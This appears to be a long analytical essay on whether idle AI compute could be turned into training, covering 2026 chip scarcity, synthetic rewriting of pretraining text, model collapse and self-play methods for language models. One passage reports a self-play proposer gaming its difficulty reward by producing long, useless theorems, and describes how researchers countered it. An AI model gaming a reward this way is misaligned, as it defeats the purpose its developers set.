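Some AI chips do sit idle. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million NVIDIA H100s, a 2022 chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI estimates that only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were running. The gap comes mostly from the three to six months between sale and installation, so it reflects how quickly companies are buying and is weak evidence of a lack of uses. Research chips also sit idle between experiments, after failed jobs and during debugging. Better scheduling can recover some of that time whether or not anyone solves the shortage of training text.

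### Signs of scarcity in 2026

Chip rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that developers had no chips to spare. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, reports that even the H100, which had been getting cheaper to rent as it aged, became sharply more expensive. Newman argues that the AI boom began with a different kind of overhang: chip factories that could switch to AI chips, huge amounts of digital text, and office work that people already did on computers. By May 2026 AI companies had used up much of that slack, and demand for compute was growing faster than supply.

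Users noticed the shortage of computing capacity in late March, when heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic scheduled its training around peak hours to reduce costs. So training and serving users already compete for the same chips, and training fills some of the off-peak hours.

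The shortage was expensive for Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company's amended share prospectus attributes the loss mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the short-term purchases at $5 billion, about half of the $9.9 billion that Sacra gives for the company's compute and infrastructure costs that quarter.

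The high rents Anthropic paid are good evidence that it had few chips switched off, and fair evidence that it had few in worthless training. A company would normally cancel useless work before paying a premium for more chips. But it might overpay in a race with rivals, or keep weak projects going in the hope that they improve. High rents also reflect what the next chip is worth in its best use, which may be serving customers, so pretraining could still be bringing poor returns.

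Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the clearest example of surplus capacity. According to Newman, it could not make use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the larger Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. So when one developer lacks a good use for its chips, a rival can rent them. For a large overhang to form, most of the industry would have to run short of good uses at the same time.

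The evidence from 2026 is seriously limited because developers may not yet have been short of text, so nobody has observed how they would use their chips if they were. The scarcity of computing capacity shows that demand from customers and researchers can absorb a rapidly growing supply while models keep improving, but not that demand would hold up if models stopped improving.

### The best case for an overhang

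Companies have to order computing capacity long before they know what it will be useful for. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. A developer that discovers in 2028 that its models have stopped improving may still be receiving capacity it ordered in 2026.

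Suppose capacity grows 2.5 times a year and developers stop ordering on the day progress stalls. If two years of orders are still on the way, capacity will grow another sixfold. If developers can leave new buildings empty and cancel the chips, it will grow only 1.6 times, or about half a year's growth. Which figure is closer depends on their contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 20 times its current annual rate of spending on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

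Demand could weaken just as this capacity arrived. Newman estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold a year. So far usage has grown faster than costs have fallen, as Axios notes, so total spending has kept rising. But much of that growth came from new models that could do new kinds of work. If models stopped improving while each task kept getting cheaper to run, the same work would need fewer chips each year. Rivals would also catch up and cut prices. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million.

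Few owners would switch off their chips in such a slump. Once a company has paid for a chip, running it costs mainly electricity, so even training that brings little benefit may be worth the expense. Chip rents would fall, so researchers would get more compute for their money. In the most realistic version of the overhang, then, most chips would keep running, but the industry would have far more capacity than its methods could use well.

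The same slump would stop computing capacity from growing much further. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors tend to fund AI in stages and look at the returns before paying for the next one. Outside money matters more as data centers get bigger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic (2026), concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute, but Anthropic's sales were soaring when it was written.

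Existing orders could therefore sustain an overhang for perhaps one to three years after progress stalled. Capacity would keep growing quickly after that only if the chips were in profitable use, which would make it expensive to move them to training.

### How much could move to training within months

A developer that found a working method would first try to use its own chips. The table combines the two best disclosures in a rough calculation of how much larger the final training effort could become, including any data or practice tasks the new method needs. If serving customers takes a third of all compute, an upper bound for Anthropic in early 2026, research takes the other two thirds. Final runs take 10% of research compute in one column, as at OpenAI in 2024, and 30% in the other, to allow for the later growth of reinforcement learning.

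| Chips moved to the final training effort | If final runs took 10% of research compute | If they took 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Half of other research | 5.5× | 2.2× |
| All other research | 10× | 3.3× |
| All other research and all serving | 15× | 5× |

Most of the reserve is in research. Taking every chip away from customers would add only half as much again and would sacrifice an enormous amount of revenue. Nolan's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, while serving customers took less than $3 billion of its compute. That is more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, although part of the revenue came through cloud partners that run Anthropic's models on their own chips. A developer would probably redirect research chips first and keep serving its customers as before.

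A developer could not move all of its research chips to the largest run, because a new method needs experiments before anyone trusts it at that scale, and those experiments use the same chips. Another commenter on Nesov's post observed that progress lags behind compute because developers need time to learn how to manage much larger runs, avoid expensive mistakes and find the data. A plausible guess is that a developer could move about half of its other research compute within a few months, which would increase the compute for the largest run two to five times.

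This reserve exists in ordinary times too. In 2024, OpenAI could have made its final training runs several times larger by giving up experiments, but it judged the experiments more valuable. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that developers would draw on the reserve by giving training a larger share of compute for another year or two. If they have done so, less of it remains to be used after a breakthrough.

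The location of the chips is another limit. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s for Anthropic, at most half of Anthropic's total. The rest was spread over other sites, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA that need different software. Pretraining works best on chips that can exchange results constantly, so distant sites are hard to combine. Producing synthetic text or attempting tasks is easier to spread across sites because each copy of a model can work alone.

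A developer can also rent chips from others. Cloud companies typically let a customer reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice, far too few for a frontier run, but larger private deals are possible. Colossus 1 alone had up to 30% as much capacity as Anthropic did at the end of 2025. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from around $3 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Its capacity grew by less than that because short-term compute costs more, but the company still expanded quickly in a tight market. In a slump, chips would be cheap and their owners would be looking for customers, so the first developer with a working method could expand even faster. If several developers learned of the method at once, they would compete for the same chips.

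## Can models write useful pretraining text for themselves?

A developer with spare chips and too little text could have its models write more. One way is rewriting, in which a language model restates an existing document in another form. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes this as the dominant method for making synthetic pretraining text by 2025. If rewriting worked well enough, a fixed stock of human text could support much larger training runs.

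### How rewriting works

The process starts with a human-written page, usually one that has passed a quality filter. A program gives the page to a rewriting model with an instruction, such as to turn it into a tutorial. Another filter discards bad output, and the developer mixes what remains with human text. Tramel's example is a sentence about California, which generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly one-fifth of it from solar power. The rewrite changes the word order and replaces "nearly one-fifth" with "close to 20%", but keeps the facts.

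Early projects had models write training text from scratch. Microsoft trained its small Phi-1 model in 2023 on about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks. Tramel argues that this approach cannot supply trillions of tokens, because nobody can list everything a model should know. The web already covers obscure subjects, and rewritten web pages cover them too.

Rewriting text with a model is cheap. Tramel estimates that a model with 3 billion parameters, running on H100 chips, can produce a billion tokens for $14 to $35. At that price, it would cost $6 million to $14 million to produce 400 trillion tokens, which is about the whole stock of human text that Villalobos and colleagues projected for 2028. If models learned as much from this text as from human text, a developer could easily afford to make up for a shortage.

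### What a rewrite can teach

Restating a page adds no new observations of the world, but it can still help a model learn.

The rewriter may add knowledge that the original text lacks. If it was trained on a lot of computer code and the new model's dataset contains little, some of its knowledge of code will pass into the rewrites. This helps a small developer that can use a stronger model as the rewriter, but it helps much less at the frontier, where no stronger model exists.

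Rewriting also presents the same facts in different ways. According to Tramel, the developers of Kimi K2 found that training on ten different rewrites once each worked at least as well as training on one rewrite ten times. DatologyAI found that only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people use language models largely for chat. Adding conversational text helped, but the benefit soon levelled off.

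Other information lies in the links between documents. A scientific paper and the program that implements it help explain each other, but ordinary pretraining treats them as unrelated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, used a similarity search to find pairs of related documents. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, then ran it on the whole collection to produce new documents. In their largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters had 50 billion unique tokens and trained on a trillion tokens in all. It did better than a model that trained on the same text 20 times, and closed a significant part of the gap to a model with 20 times as much unique text. The document-writing model had learned only from the same collection, so the improvement cannot have come from a stronger teacher model.

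A model can also write out reasoning that human authors leave implicit. In one NVIDIA method that Tramel describes, a model reads a passage about a chemical reaction and writes a hard question inspired by it. A model then answers the question step by step without seeing the passage. In another experiment, researchers made such reasoning a fifth of the pretraining data for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its score on coding tests rose from 41% to 50%, and its advantage grew after later training. *It's All Training* (2026) trains a model with 600 million parameters entirely on synthetic text based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Without the reasoning, the model scored up to 10 percentage points lower on some tests. However, any model able to write such a collection has learned from far more than 50,000 articles.

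Filtering also adds information through the choice of which outputs to keep. It works best for code, since a developer can run each program and discard those that fail.

### Rewriting when human text is plentiful

The most thorough measurement comes from Nicholas Roberts, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Unlike most earlier work, it counts the compute spent on writing as well as on training:

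C = 6ND + 4N_r R D

N and D are again the model's parameters and training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. Each rewritten token costs about 2N_r FLOP for reading the source and 2N_r for writing the new version. Their law for the loss is

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F

The first two terms are the familiar penalties for limited size and limited data. F is a penalty for repeating human text, and is zero when there is plenty. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and it depends on the share of rewrites:

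E(R) = E₀ − u ln(1 − (1 − p)R) − v ln(q + (1 − q)R)

The variable u measures how much of the test text is covered better by human text, and v measures how much is covered better by rewrites. The variable p measures how well rewrites cover the first part, and q measures how well human text covers the second. The term with u grows as rewrites displace human text, while the term with v shrinks as rewrites fill gaps in the human text.

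Based on the fitted constants, a 10% share of rewrites lowers E(R) by 0.076, almost as much as the best share, 33%, which lowers it by 0.083. Using only rewrites lowers it by just 0.015.

Roberts and colleagues fit the law by training hundreds of models on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, mixed with rewrites by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The rewrites were tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, and questions and answers. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. It rose because writing takes less compute relative to training as the trained model gets bigger, not because the rewrites become more informative. In the largest run, writing took under 2% of the compute.

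They then trained four models with 22 billion parameters each, using 76 billion tokens and 10^22 FLOP per model. The table gives their losses in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. "Varied text" is the average over 16 sources, including Wikipedia, social media and code.

| Share of rewrites | Varied text | Mathematics | Code | Questions answered correctly |
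|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2, the rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

The model trained on a mixture with 32% rewrites beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, using about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. A rewriter's ability therefore does not strictly limit a model trained partly on its rewrites. But this model was 13 times larger than its rewriter and also learned from human text.

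Most of the improvement came from filling gaps in FineWeb-Edu. A third of the average gain on varied text came from the only source made up of code, which FineWeb-Edu largely lacks and SmolLM2 had been trained on. On a large sample of ordinary web pages, rewrites made almost no difference (0.827 without them, 0.828 with them), and the share of questions answered correctly barely changed.

Results from a second dataset support the same conclusion. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a stronger open dataset, the best share of rewrites fell to about 8% and the improvement in loss to 0.006. Their fitted laws imply that at 10^22 FLOP, a developer with only FineWeb-Edu would need about 32 times the training compute to do as well without rewrites, while a developer with DCLM would need only about 1.2 times. Frontier developers already mix in plenty of code and mathematics,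 so their situation is probably closer to the DCLM case.

Earlier studies reported large gains, but over weak baselines. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using unfiltered web pages as the human text. Training on rewrites alone worked no better than training on those pages. A mixture with one third rewrites reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets, and the best share of rewrites was again around 30%. Textbook-style text written from scratch did worse. Some of the speed-up probably came from cleaning up the unfiltered pages.

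*BeyondWeb* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic, matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. That is a 7.7-fold speed-up, and Tramel calculates that total compute falls by more than 80% even when generating the synthetic text is included. But DatologyAI, which sells data curation, made the synthetic text by rewriting carefully selected pages from DCLM, so the speed-up also reflects better source pages. The speed-up was 2.7-fold over an existing NVIDIA set of rewrites.

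### Rewriting when human text is scarce

A developer short of text needs to know whether training on rewrites of that text works better than repeating it. Roberts and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of 5 billion human-written tokens and models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter was the same size as the model being trained and had itself trained on the same 5 billion tokens once. So that it could follow instructions, it also trained on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. It therefore had little outside knowledge to add to its rewrites.

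With human text alone, loss began to rise after about three passes. Mixing in rewrites did better than the best run on human text at every model size. At the largest budget, the best mixture for the model with 3 billion parameters was 71% rewrites, with about five passes over the human text and 58 billion tokens of rewrites, nearly 12 times the original set. Its loss was about 1.165 bits per byte. The run on human text alone reached 1.241 before it began to overfit, which is a fairer comparison than its final loss of 1.512. Writing the extra text took nearly a third of the total compute, so this use of rewriting could occupy a lot of chips.

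The human-only runs might have done better with stronger regularization. Roberts and colleagues chose their training settings using a small model trained on 2.5 billion tokens of plentiful text, but Kim and colleagues had found that repeated reading needs very different settings. The experiment shows that rewriting can beat ordinary repetition, but not how large the advantage would be if the repetition runs used the best settings.

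Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are more pessimistic. They estimate what each rewritten or repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. In their law, the data term becomes

B/(D + ηD′)^b

where D is now the amount of fresh text, D′ the amount of rewritten or repeated text, and η the value of each extra token, between 0 and 1. As D′ grows, the total extra value ηD′ approaches a ceiling of SD. S falls as models get larger and as they have more fresh text per parameter:

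S = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

Both exponents are negative, and they are much steeper for rewrites (−1.52 and −1.30) than for repeats (−0.42 and −0.41). With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give these ceilings:

| Model size | Unlimited rewrites, as a multiple of the fresh text | Unlimited repeats, as a multiple of the fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 18 | 11 |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 4 |
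| 7 billion | 0.03 | 1.5 |

On this basis they forecast that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues dispute this because their model with 22 billion parameters had a lower loss when rewrites replaced a third of the fresh human text. A rewritten token was therefore worth more than a fresh one, which the rival formula does not allow for.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The 22-billion-parameter model had plenty of human text, but the forecast is about developers who have run short of it. The largest model tested with scarce text had 3 billion parameters and fewer than two human-written tokens per parameter. Under those conditions, unlimited rewrites are worth about four times the original text according to the formula from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, so the formula does not rule out the gains that Roberts and colleagues found.

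The two groups also tested their models on different text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured loss on documents from the same collection they trained on, so the rewrites could add little that the human text didn't already cover. Roberts and colleagues tested on sources that included many kinds of text that FineWeb-Edu lacks. Their formula implies that if the test text comes from the training collection and human text is plentiful, the best share of rewrites is zero.

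Neither study establishes what would happen with frontier models. A developer with 40 trillion human-written tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters would have 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the pessimistic formula predicts almost no benefit from rewrites, but the model would be more than 3,000 times larger than any used to fit the formula.

Mathematics is a more promising case, since a model can make up new problems as well as restate old ones. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from mathematical web pages, recombined them across documents, and had models write questions and answers about the combinations. They then further trained existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 71.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They projected scores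 of 81.6% at 300 billion tokens and only 83.2% at 4 trillion, so they put the plateau at about 300 billion.

That plateau is a weak forecast, because it lies 67 times beyond the largest experiment. In the same projections, a model with 3 billion parameters eventually overtakes the one with 8 billion, scoring 84.4% against 83.2%, which suggests that the curves are unreliable that far beyond the data. The plateau also applies to only one method and one test with a maximum score of 100%, so it is little evidence about synthetic text in general.

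### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text can also make models worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare material and become more uniform.

This can happen even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose 100 documents cover 100 different topics. A model learns that each topic makes up 1% of the collection and writes 100 new documents, choosing each topic at random. The chance that a given topic never comes up is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63 topics remain. If each later model learns only from the previous model's documents, a lost topic can't return, and about 47 topics remain after the second round and about 16 after the tenth.

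The loss depends on throwing away the original documents. If each new model also trains on the original 100, no topic can disappear. Tramel cites a 2024 paper by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues as evidence that mixing synthetic data with real data also prevents collapse in practice. Rewriting human documents gives further protection, because each new document takes its topic from a human one rather than getting it by chance.

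Some theorists had predicted harm even from a single round. According to Kang and colleagues, one group argued that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse, and supported this with experiments on a small model and a collection of children's stories. Kang and colleagues tested only single rounds. They found no such harm from rewrites at any scale they tested, but they did see some of the predicted damage with textbook-style text written from scratch.

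Keeping the original documents does not correct errors in the rewritten ones. One of SmolLM2's rewrites dates the creation of NEPAD, an African development programme, to 1999, a year that does not appear in the source. Roberts and colleagues found arithmetic mistakes and invented details in other examples, but did not measure how common they were. Developers also have to know which documents humans wrote. Roberts and colleagues excluded all web pages collected after 2022 to limit AI-written text in their human data, but a developer that wants recent pages cannot do this.

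### How much synthetic text developers use

Synthetic text is already a standard part of pretraining data. Tramel gives the first three amounts in this table, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the last.

| Model or dataset | Year | Synthetic tokens | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 2023 | 7 billion | Not given |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 400 billion | About 40% |
| Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA dataset | 2024 | 1.9 trillion | 30% |
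| Trinity Large | 2026 | Over 8 trillion | Up to about 40% |

The share for Trinity Large is based on the assumption that all the synthetic text went into its 20-trillion-token mixture, from which the developers drew 17 trillion tokens for training. DatologyAI made the synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion tokens of which were rewritten web pages.

Other developers use synthetic text for particular skills. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 10.6 trillion tokens that includes synthetic code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, lists synthetic text among the sources of its 8.2 trillion tokens. The developers generated this text with stronger open models as well as their own, so the model was trained partly on the output of other companies' models. The leading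 American developers have no stronger public models to learn from, but *BeyondWeb* includes xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it.

### Why the gains look gradual

Developers have adopted rewriting over several years, and its effects change smoothly with scale. Roberts and colleagues fitted their scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and predicted the losses of runs 33 times larger to within 1.4%. Their results show no sign of a threshold beyond which rewriting suddenly becomes much more useful.

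The small size of the effect also makes a large jump less likely. If rewrites make up 30% of the training data, a given amount of human text fills a dataset 1.4 times as large, which covers about five months of dataset growth at the historical rate. The best share of rewrites is higher when text is scarce, but developers who already use rewriting would increase their share gradually as supply tightened. If a 10% share brings most of the benefit, these developers already have much of the gain.

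Rewriting could still produce rapid progress if each model wrote better text for the next. This is conceivable, given the model that beat its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, but the experiments described here ran only one round. They also suggest that a second round would not add much, since better rewriters hardly help. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter did no better than an 8-billion-parameter one, and sometimes did worse. Roberts and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model rewrites from a 3-billion-parameter one, which closed at most 22% of the gap between the two sizes in the best mixtures.

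Using a stronger model to rewrite existing pages may not improve the training text much, because restating a page is easy. Solving new problems is harder, so a stronger model should produce better training material that way, as long as there is a way to check its answers.

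## Can self-play take the place of human examples?

Self-play is the candidate method closest to the breakthrough in the scenario, because it has already let programs become skilled at board games using computing power and no human examples. In 2017 a program given only the rules of Go reached superhuman strength within days. Researchers have since tried to train language models in a similar way.

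### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It had studied expert human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

1. A neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win.
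2. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds stronger moves than the network would pick alone.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual winner more closely. The next games start from the improved network.

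In symbols, training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's forecast, p is its probability for a move, π is the search's probability for the same move, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term is weight decay on the network's parameters, θ.

The search drives the improvement because it always gives the network a stronger player to imitate. In the final version, the network's Elo rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of just 200 points means the stronger side wins about three games in four.

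In Go, human examples provided a head start but no lasting advantage. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and design but also drew on human data.

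AlphaZero, a more general version, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. Those few hours took a great deal of computing power, as DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 of a newer type to train the network. Separate chips can play separate games, so a developer with many spare chips could quickly put them to use with a method like this.

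### What Go has and language lacks

The rules of Go are exact, so a program can work out the consequences of any move by itself. Each game also has a clear winner. And because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always at the right level, from beginner at the start of training to champion at the end.

Most writing has neither exact rules nor a clear winner. Computer code and formal mathematics are much closer to Go, because a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, can determine whether an answer is right.

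Even in these fields, a model needs a supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. A fixed collection becomes too easy as the model improves, and the model may learn nothing from the hardest problems if it never solves them. Researchers therefore have models write new problems during training. This is riskier than having a model play Go against an opponent, which is hard to beat only if it plays well, because a model can write problems that are hard simply because they are long and convoluted.

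### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a proposer usually sets tasks and a solver attempts them. They may be two copies of a model or one model in two roles. Reinforcement learning trains the solver to succeed and the proposer to set tasks that the solver can complete only some of the time.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles. Each task involves a short Python program, its input and its output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest: the output, a suitable input, or the program itself. Python runs the code to check the answer. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

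1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task that the solver manages once in eight attempts therefore earns 7/8, while one that it never solves earns nothing.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python. Their proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, so s becomes the share of answers that agree with it. The proposer's reward is

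1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble one another. This reward is highest when half the answers agree. From 8,000 questions, the method keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and trains the solver to give the most common answer.

Both methods raised test scores. *Absolute Zero* raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the training used only code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written mathematics problems. *R-Zero*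 raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's by about five points.

The word "zero" in these names refers to the practice problems. All the models had already been pretrained on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. The methods can replace problems and answers that people would otherwise have to write for a later stage of training, but they do not supply the pretraining text that runs short in the scenario.

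Other researchers have extended the approach to new kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives the models a search tool, *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third model that writes code to draw pictures for visual questions, and *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning over long documents.

### Why the gains stop

AlphaGo Zero improved steadily throughout its training, but self-play in language models has usually stalled early. Huang and colleagues report these average mathematics scores for *R-Zero*, in percent:

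| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model later got worse, though the largest took longest to decline. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar pattern when models trained repeatedly on their own answers. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, and further rounds brought little improvement or made it worse.

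**Narrowing tasks.** A proposer can earn its reward with a few kinds of hard but useless problem. Bailey, Wen and colleagues observed this in formal mathematics (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). When reward depended only on difficulty, the proposer drifted towards long theorems whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or". Over 80% of the theorems it produced had such conclusions, compared with under 10% of the original problems. The solver had more solvable problems to practise on but made less progress on the ones that mattered.

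To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues gave the proposer a specific unsolved theorem each time and asked for an easier, related one. They also added a guide, a third copy of the model that scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score, so a hard problem that is irrelevant or unclear gets little reward.

Self-play ran for 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems, using a prover with 7 billion parameters. The prover eventually solved more of them than a version with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts per theorem. That comparison favors the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on them throughout. A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same small model on the same theorems and never solved 1,346 of them. Self-play solved almost 10% of those, though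 it also ran for longer.

Bailey and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to estimate where each method would level off. Self-play's limit was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The full method would solve 67.1% of the theorems, slightly more than the 65.5% for a version without the guide. Even with the full method, about a third of the theorems would remain unsolved however long the training ran. Giving the proposer specific targets mattered more than the guide, since a version with neither did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

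The solver's attempts can also lose variety. With one common training method, they became almost identical, so the solver solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, and self-play then added almost nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning.

When the most common answer counts as correct, a model can train itself to repeat a common mistake. Outside mathematics and code, there may be no correct answer to vote on, so the reward has to come from another model's judgment. Yu and colleagues tested such judges on 150 comparisons where length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%. With a written scoring guide, both reached 75%.

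*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The judge has to learn which answers are better without relying on its own judgments, so they trained it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. The solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, since only the solver is trained to answer well. An answer the models assemble from smaller steps should also be better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

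An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked these assumptions. It preferred the solver's answer in 88% of cases in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in 21% of cases at first, and in 70% to 80% by the later rounds, once the solver could handle the steps reliably.

With this method, models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters kept improving through all ten rounds of the experiment. The smaller one gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. *R-Zero* peaked after two rounds in the same tests. When Chu and colleagues kept the judge fixed, progress levelled off after about three rounds, which is good evidence that a weak judge was limiting the solver's progress. But their judge began as an existing reward model, trained to score answers the way people would, so some human judgment entered the loop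 from outside.

A model that trains only on its own answers cannot learn facts it never knew. *Dr. Zero* reports that earlier methods often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data. Human examples also broaden the problems a model sets. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each without examples. By a standard measure of variety, the most varied set contained about 12 distinct kinds of query, compared with 20 in a reference set of 175 examples. When the proposer drew on all 175 examples, the variety of its queries rose to 29.

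A verifier can add information that the model lacks. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write short programs in Lua and predict what they would print. The Lua interpreter supplied the correct output, and the model trained on programs it got wrong at least once in four tries. The collection grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100 over three rounds. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and then 16.7%.

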